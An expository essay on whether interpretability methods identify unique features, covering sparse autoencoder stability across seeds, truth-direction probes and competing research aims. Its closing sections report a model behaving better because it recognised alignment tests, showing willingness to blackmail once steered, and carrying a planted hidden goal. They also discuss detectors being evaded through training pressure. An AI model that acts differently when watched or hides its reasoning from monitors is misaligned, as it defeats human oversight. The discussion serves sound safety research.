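Sparse autoencoders already assume linearity. They approximate an activation vector h as Dz, where each column of the dictionary D is the direction of one feature and the code z gives how strongly each feature is active. Most entries of z are zero. There are usually far more features than dimensions, so without this sparsity the same h would have infinitely many codes.

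Suppose for now that we know D. If two different codes, each with at most k active features, gave the same activations, their difference would have at most 2k active features, and D would map it to zero. This is impossible if any 2k columns of D are linearly independent, so under that condition codes are unique. Zhou and Klindt use this requirement, called the spark condition, to prove that a classifier's activations can determine sparse latent variables even when there are fewer dimensions than variables.

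For example, suppose a network has two-dimensional activations and three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. No two of these directions are parallel, so if only one feature is ever active, we can always tell which. If two can be active, the vector (2, 1) has more than one explanation. It could be the sum of (1, 0) with strength 2 and (0, 1) with strength 1, or of (1, 0) with strength 1 and (1, 1)/√2 with strength √2.

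In practice, the autoencoder must also learn the dictionary, which is harder. Suppose the network represents "French text" as u = (1, 0) and "a question" as v = (0, 1). A quarter of inputs have only the first feature, a quarter have only the second and half have both. We train an autoencoder with two dictionary entries and allow it only one active feature per input. Let w = (1, 1)/√2 be the direction for French questions.

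| Dictionary | Error for French only | Error for question only | Error for both | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u and v (the true features) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| u and w | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| v and w | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The true dictionary has the largest error, because the two features occur together so often that giving the combination its own entry lowers the error. The other two dictionaries have equal error, so the autoencoder could learn either one, depending on the random seed. Turning w slightly towards the missing feature reduces the error to about 0.11 but leaves the two tied. Allowing two active features doesn't solve the problem either, because many pairs of directions then reconstruct every input exactly and sparsity no longer helps to choose between them.

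In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, the variables found by unsupervised dictionary learning had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true latent variables when only one was active at a time, but this correlation fell markedly as more became active at once. They also say the largest gap in their theory is whether a true sparse process underlies real data.

### Features that return with a new seed

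Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random seed. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights, then matched the features across each pair to maximize average similarity. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

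For Pythia-160M, 42% of an autoencoder's 32,768 features were shared across seeds, compared with 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine Pythia autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in one still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had clear interpretations, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, though shared features were easier to interpret on average.

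Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced it. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, showed less overlap than older ones that penalise the total activation. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss. If this is the only cause, a single best dictionary might exist that training fails to find. They prefer, however, to treat the features as a useful way of dividing up the activation space, without assuming that these are the features the model really uses.

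A larger experiment suggests the disagreement is less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with 42%, because they used a different model and compared only decoder vectors. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

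The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Although the features changed from run to run, together they spanned much the same part of the activation space. The data appear to determine this space but not the axes within it, as with the rotated Gaussian variables.

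This supports a weaker version of premise 4, in which autoencoders reliably find many individual features but only the region that the others occupy. The small effect on average loss offers only limited reassurance, because a rarely active feature can hardly affect an average, however much it matters on the few inputs where it is active.

### Autoencoders designed to agree

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) apply the first section's definition of statistical identifiability, which here requires two runs to learn the same dictionary and assign the same codes to each input, up to the order and sign of the features. They prove that learning the same dictionary doesn't guarantee the same codes, because for some dictionaries another encoder can reconstruct the data equally well with different features active, as with the vector (2, 1).

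Their positive theorem requires D to roughly preserve the size of codes:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

A small δ means that the features involved are nearly perpendicular. The classical version of this condition covers every possible combination of features, too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for features active in either of two inputs drawn from the data. In the French example, the true dictionary has δ = 0, while u and w, which are 45 degrees apart, have δ = 0.71. The theorem also requires accurate reconstruction and sufficiently varied combinations of features, so no two features may always occur together. Two runs that meet these conditions nearly agree, and the remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction becomes exact.

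They then modified a TopK autoencoder in three steps. They let features have negative strengths, added a penalty for violating the condition on D, and replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its code over several iterations. The table shows how much two runs agreed on which features were active, measured as the number active in both divided by the number active in either.

| Autoencoder | Simulated data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2, a vision model |
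|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| With negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With the multistep encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On simulated data with a known sparse dictionary, the full method solved the problem almost completely. On real activations, its runs agreed with each other less than the ordinary autoencoder's, even though it reconstructed the activations more accurately. Nelson and colleagues suspect the optimiser is the cause. Another possibility is that real activations are not sparse combinations of fixed directions, in which case there is no correct dictionary to find.

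Agreement between runs would also not show that the features are the right ones. If two real features have similar directions, as "red" and "orange" might, a penalty that favours perpendicular directions could make every run misrepresent them in the same way. Nelson and colleagues claim only statistical identifiability, which they regard as a minimum requirement for recovering true features.

### Structure in untrained networks

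The salmon in the title of Méloux and colleagues' paper comes from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and, using a standard analysis, found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for chance matches.

Interpretability methods can give similarly plausible results for networks that have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues took BERT, an early language model, randomised all its weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components of the activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance. They also cite Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on randomly initialised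 transformers and found features that looked interpretable.

The comparison with the salmon is inexact because a dead fish has no information about the photographs, while a random network's activations carry information about the words in a review. Words such as "awful" are good evidence of the review's tone. As with lazy training, the probe's success doesn't show that the network learned anything about sentiment.

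Méloux and colleagues propose testing a result by applying the same method to many copies of the network with random weights, and counting the result only if it exceeds what these copies produce. When they did this for probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. This check would reject Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear alignments in the language task, because they were already perfect before training. It could keep the linear alignments, which improved as the model learned.

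They consider this a very weak test, because it shows only that a result depends on training. If a trained network has two pathways that can each complete a sentence with "Ana", and no random copy has either, a circuit through either pathway passes the test. The two circuits are still conflicting explanations of how the network chose the name.

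## What interpretability research should aim for

Whether conflicting explanations of a network are a problem depends on what the explanations are for. Someone who wants to know how a network chose the name "Ana" has to decide between the two circuits, but someone who only wants to stop it from choosing the wrong name can edit whichever is easier. Researchers have defended at least five aims for the field, which differ greatly in how much identifiability they require. We can compare them by applying each to the same finding, that language models seem to have a direction in activation space for whether a statement is true.

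### A direction that separates true from false

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave language models true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded the activations at the final full stop. Their linear probe scores an activation vector h as w·(h − μ), where μ is the average activation. They trained w, the truth direction, so that true statements tend to score above zero and false ones below. Researchers usually report the probe's AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

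*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of claim: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within works of fiction, and descriptions of right and wrong behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the activations do contain a more general direction, which training on the narrower datasets had not found.

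| Aim | What would count as success for the truth direction | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the world's latent variables | It tracks truth itself, and not something that usually accompanies truth | Try it on false statements that people often repeat |
| Describe the network's own mechanism | We know step by step how the network computes and uses it | Edit an early layer and predict the activations of later ones |
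| Predict or change behaviour | It works for a chosen practical task | Try it on a kind of lie absent from its training data |
| State exactly what the evidence identifies | The claim comes with every alternative that fits the evidence | Look for a different direction that passes the same tests |
| Explain how training produces structure | We can forecast when it will appear | Train networks on data in which falsehoods cluster to different degrees |

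### The world's latent variables

Klindt and colleagues' programme, described in the first section, is the clearest defence of the first aim. It requires structural identifiability, and therefore depends on all four premises. When the aim is truth, even choosing the target is difficult.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on synthetic data with a known latent variable, T. Each training sequence has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "Paris, France, Canberra, Australia". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. T records which case holds. A network that infers T from the first pair can predict the second attribute better. When there are very many possible attributes, this reduces its average loss on the second attribute by the entropy of T, which is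 1 bit if ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits if ρ = 0.99. The trained transformers developed a direction in their activations that separated correct sequences from random ones.

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the same inference helps in predicting real text because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, they found that two event descriptions from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. This evidence is rather indirect, because the label marks events that did not happen, and an article can accurately report that an event did not happen.

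The more serious objection is that "true" in this artificial world means "usual in the training data". If a misconception appeared more often than its correction, the same mechanism would put the misconception on the true side. The network would then have recovered a latent variable of the text, perhaps the reliability or conventionality of its source, but not a fact about the world. If people often repeat claims because they are true, frequency is a useful clue to truth, but a probe could still be detecting only frequency. Showing which of the two the direction follows would require data in which they differ, such as common misconceptions.

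### The network's own mechanism

Researchers can find out how a network sorts statements without deciding what truth is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network which generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over learned representations. They call the idealised version of this explanation the ur-explanation, and the researcher's job is to extract it. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate states also match the network's activations at each layer.

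Ravfogel and colleagues' analysis of a small transformer shows what success could look like. In a simplified version, when the network processes "Paris", it subtracts the vector for Paris and adds one for the expected country, France. When it processes a country, it adds the vector for the matching city and subtracts the one for the country. The four vectors cancel after "Paris, France" but not after "Paris, Australia", where they leave a remainder of length 2 if they are perpendicular and each has length 1. The network then divides its activations by their total length, which makes their other components larger after a correct pair and the next prediction more confident. Without this normalisation step, no linear probe could separate true from false pairs at the position of the first attribute.

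The computation in a real language model is less tidy. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple positive statements in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10, the AUROC was close to 0, which means the probes almost always ranked false negated statements as truer than true ones. We would expect this if the early layers encoded whether the city and country match but did not yet incorporate the "not". In layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and one that doesn't reverse explained about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about a third, and in the middle layers the second explained more.

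The depth at which truth became readable also depended on the task. Truth became readable in much later layers for sums than for simple facts. For statements about how many of five cities are in a given country, it also became readable only in later layers. With only two cities, it was readable in early layers, probably because the model could compare two facts without counting. An explanation of the mechanism can include all of these stages without needing one variable that stands for truth throughout the network.

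This aim can succeed even if premise 1 fails, but it depends heavily on premise 4. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique, whereas Méloux and colleagues found thousands of conflicting interpretations of tiny networks. Requiring explanations to match the network at every layer would rule out those that only reproduce its output, but two researchers could still interpret the same activations as different logic. The aim also depends on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, which they regard as a precondition for the whole field. The conjecture may hold for some networks and fail for others, and they accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics.

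### Whatever predicts or changes behaviour

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team turned away from complete reverse engineering. The team now works on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models. Solving one would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal for future models. The team tries the simplest methods first, and a method doesn't have to find the only correct description of the network.

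Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model whose rate of misbehaviour in alignment tests had fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

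The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to improve the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. It learned more from practical tests than from this work. For example, probes built on sparse features mostly didn't generalise better to unfamiliar data, though the team had expected them to. The team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

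By this standard, a single model can have several useful truth directions. Ying and colleagues separated general directions, which worked for every kind of claim, from specialised ones, which worked for only one. They then added each direction to the activations of a smaller Llama model as it answered 1,024 factual questions. The specialised directions raised the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one of the same type by about 5% on average, and the general directions lowered them by about 7%. A practical researcher could use a general direction for monitoring and specialised ones for steering. However, the comparison somewhat favours the specialised directions, because most of them came from factual data like the test questions.

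A method can meet a practical standard for the wrong reason. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained to recognise lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had a perfect score of 1.000 on the other two. But the lies shared a template, which the probe may have learned to recognise instead. Google DeepMind similarly warns about a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now".

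Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that even this aim needs some identifiability. Success on a proxy task is evidence about new situations only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail in those situations. For example, according to the DeepMind account of the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, several directions completely suppressed the model's remarks about being tested but did not bring out its willingness to blackmail. Anyone who checked only the remarks would have considered all these directions equally good.

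### The case for full reverse engineering

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that full understanding is still worth pursuing. Gao compares practical methods to looking for a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works also has a better idea of when it will stop working.

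Gao also points to progress on circuits. A 2022 study explained how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Ana and Ben with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Newer circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these circuits come from models that researchers trained from scratch to have sparse connections, so they don't show that existing models are equally simple. Gao concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

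One reader's objection seems to me harder to answer than the lack of progress so far.

No one could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and an answer about one part depends on the assumption that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. If the aim is reduced to strong but incomplete arguments, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic aim.

The two camps also disagree about how discoveries happen. In a discussion of the DeepMind essay, one commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have planned their work around its eventual uses. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps, which can reduce risk substantially without a complete theory.

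*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers questions using only that list. This gives researchers a measurable task and a reason to expect the assistant to learn about the whole model. But two assistants could both predict accurately while dividing the same activations into different concepts.

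### Claims that come with their alternatives

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions that would reveal it, and the equivalence class, which is the set of answers equally consistent with the evidence. Following Judea Pearl, they distinguish three levels of evidence: association, intervention and counterfactual. For the truth direction, a successful probe shows only an association between activations and truth. If adding the direction changes the model's answers, that shows the average effect of this edit on the prompts tested. Neither result establishes a counterfactual, such as the claim that the model would have answered a particular question correctly if this part of its activations alone had been different.

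In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half were judged to use wording that could suggest more than the evidence supported. For instance, "encodes" can suggest that a network uses a variable when the experiment only decoded it.

The phrase "the truth direction" has this problem. Ying and colleagues removed their general direction from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this and found five perpendicular directions that all separated true statements from false ones well.

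Two directions can also look different and still be equivalent for a particular purpose. Ying and colleagues compare probes w_A and w_B by

w_AᵀΣw_B / √[(w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so the directions seem nearly opposite. But the correlation between their scores is 0.998, because the second coordinate hardly varies. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, this measure predicted how well a probe would transfer to another dataset almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity.

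The two probes are interchangeable for reading these activations but not for steering. Adding (1, 3) pushes the second coordinate far above its usual range, while adding (1, −3) pushes it far below, so the network could react quite differently. Joshi and colleagues suggest different requirements for different tasks. Classification requires recovering the latent variables only up to a linear map and a shift, since a linear probe can adapt to either. Steering may require only the subspace that holds a group of related concepts, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires recovering each variable separately. They leave open whether weaker requirements would suffice.

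The available data limit what anyone can identify. If every true statement in a dataset is also what the user expects to hear, no analysis of that dataset can separate truth from expectation. Ying and colleagues separated the two by prompting the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that false statements met the user's expectations. They labelled true statements as lies, so a probe that followed literal truth should score close to 0, and one that followed expectation close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary claims scored about 0.55, which neither truth nor expectation explains on its own.

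However, careful wording can't make up for missing evidence, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally difficult to obtain. Researchers can use their approach to work out which conclusions the evidence supports, but not to decide which conclusions are worth the effort.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an explanation without first specifying that explanation. They make variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit for a task, which should leave the explanation intact. They then check whether a variant's representations are closer to those of another variant of the same network or to those of the other network. The score is 1 if the two outcomes are equally likely and 0 if variants of the same network are always closer.

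They tested the method on hand-built transformers that use six different procedures to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the procedures sort the numbers and two count to find duplicates. The score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. For sentences like the one about Ana and Ben, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

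If a small and a large model judged statements the same way, researchers could study the small one and apply the explanation to both. The score would not show whether the shared method depends on whether a claim is true or on how often people repeat it. The procedure also needs a starting circuit, and different valid circuits could lead to different variants.

### How training produces the structure

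Simon and colleagues propose a theory of training that they call learning mechanics. It would predict measurable properties of a trained network from its architecture, data and learning rule. They expect it to relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology, and one of their goals is a more rigorous foundation for safety work. This aim addresses premise 3 directly, because it requires an account of which solution training selects, though not a unique human-readable description of that solution.

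In a small example, Ravfogel and colleagues found that their networks first memorised which attribute belongs to which subject, and only later began to separate true from false sequences linearly. They also proved that three large gradient steps produce the essential structure in a simplified version of the model.

That structure appeared even when every training sequence was true and inferring T could not lower the loss. When the researchers also trained the attention weights on only true sequences, the network learned to attend only to the current token and could no longer handle false sequences. So whether the direction arose depended on which parts of the network could change, and not only on whether it helped prediction.

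Further training can alter truth directions too. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of claim scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. A good theory of training would let us predict the size of the shift and determine whether it causes sycophancy.

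The main weakness of this aim is its focus on coarse, aggregate properties, which Simon and colleagues chose deliberately. They compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world. But a coarser theory could predict the loss and the typical strength of thousands of features and still omit the one feature that matters for a particular safety problem.

### Detecting deception

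A lie detector has to recognise statements that the model itself represents as false, so recovering the world's latent variables is the wrong aim for this purpose. A direction that perfectly tracked whether statements are true would flag honest mistakes and miss lies that happened to be true. Ying and colleagues identified sycophantic lies by comparing the model's answer with the one it had given before it saw the user's opinion.

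The pragmatic aim suits detecting known kinds of lies, provided researchers state which kinds they tested. Even then, a detector with a high AUROC can miss many lies. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a truth direction with a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 models. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it typically caught only half of the cases it should have. If a deception detector performed equally well on a million answers from a model, 1,000 of them deceptive, it would miss 500 deceptive answers and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

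Researchers also need reliably labelled examples to measure such rates. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that we lack examples that anyone can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. They consider the proposed workarounds useful but insufficient on their own.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, has a more modest target. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he suggested that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, if other techniques fill the gaps. When misses are random, repeated monitoring makes up for them. A concept with a 10% chance of being missed each time would be missed three times in a row only once in a thousand cases. But monitoring more often would never reveal the 10% of concepts that the method cannot detect.

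Those concepts are probably not a random sample. Methods that rank features by variance favour strong ones, and sparse autoencoders reproduce rarely active features less reliably. A model that deceived people only in unusual circumstances might use a feature that is both weak and rare. A probe can still find a weak feature if researchers have labelled examples of the behaviour, but they have none for an unknown form of deception. A commenter on Gao's essay warns that using a detector's output in training rewards a model for representations that the detector can't read, which could make deception even harder to find.

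To rule out hidden deception, researchers would need to account for everything in the network that could produce it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend full reverse engineering when the goal is to guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent, although they note that the method's results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. Knowing the network's mechanism would be enough, whether or not it mirrored the world. A theory of training could help predict when deceptive strategies are likely to develop, but it couldn't show that a particular network has none.

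Researchers can at least measure what their methods miss. In one experiment that Google DeepMind describes, a team fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Repeating this with goals that affect behaviour less and less often, or take up less and less of the activations, would show where each method begins to fail. The DeepMind team cautions that models altered in this way can have their own quirks, so a method that finds every planted goal might still miss one that arose naturally.
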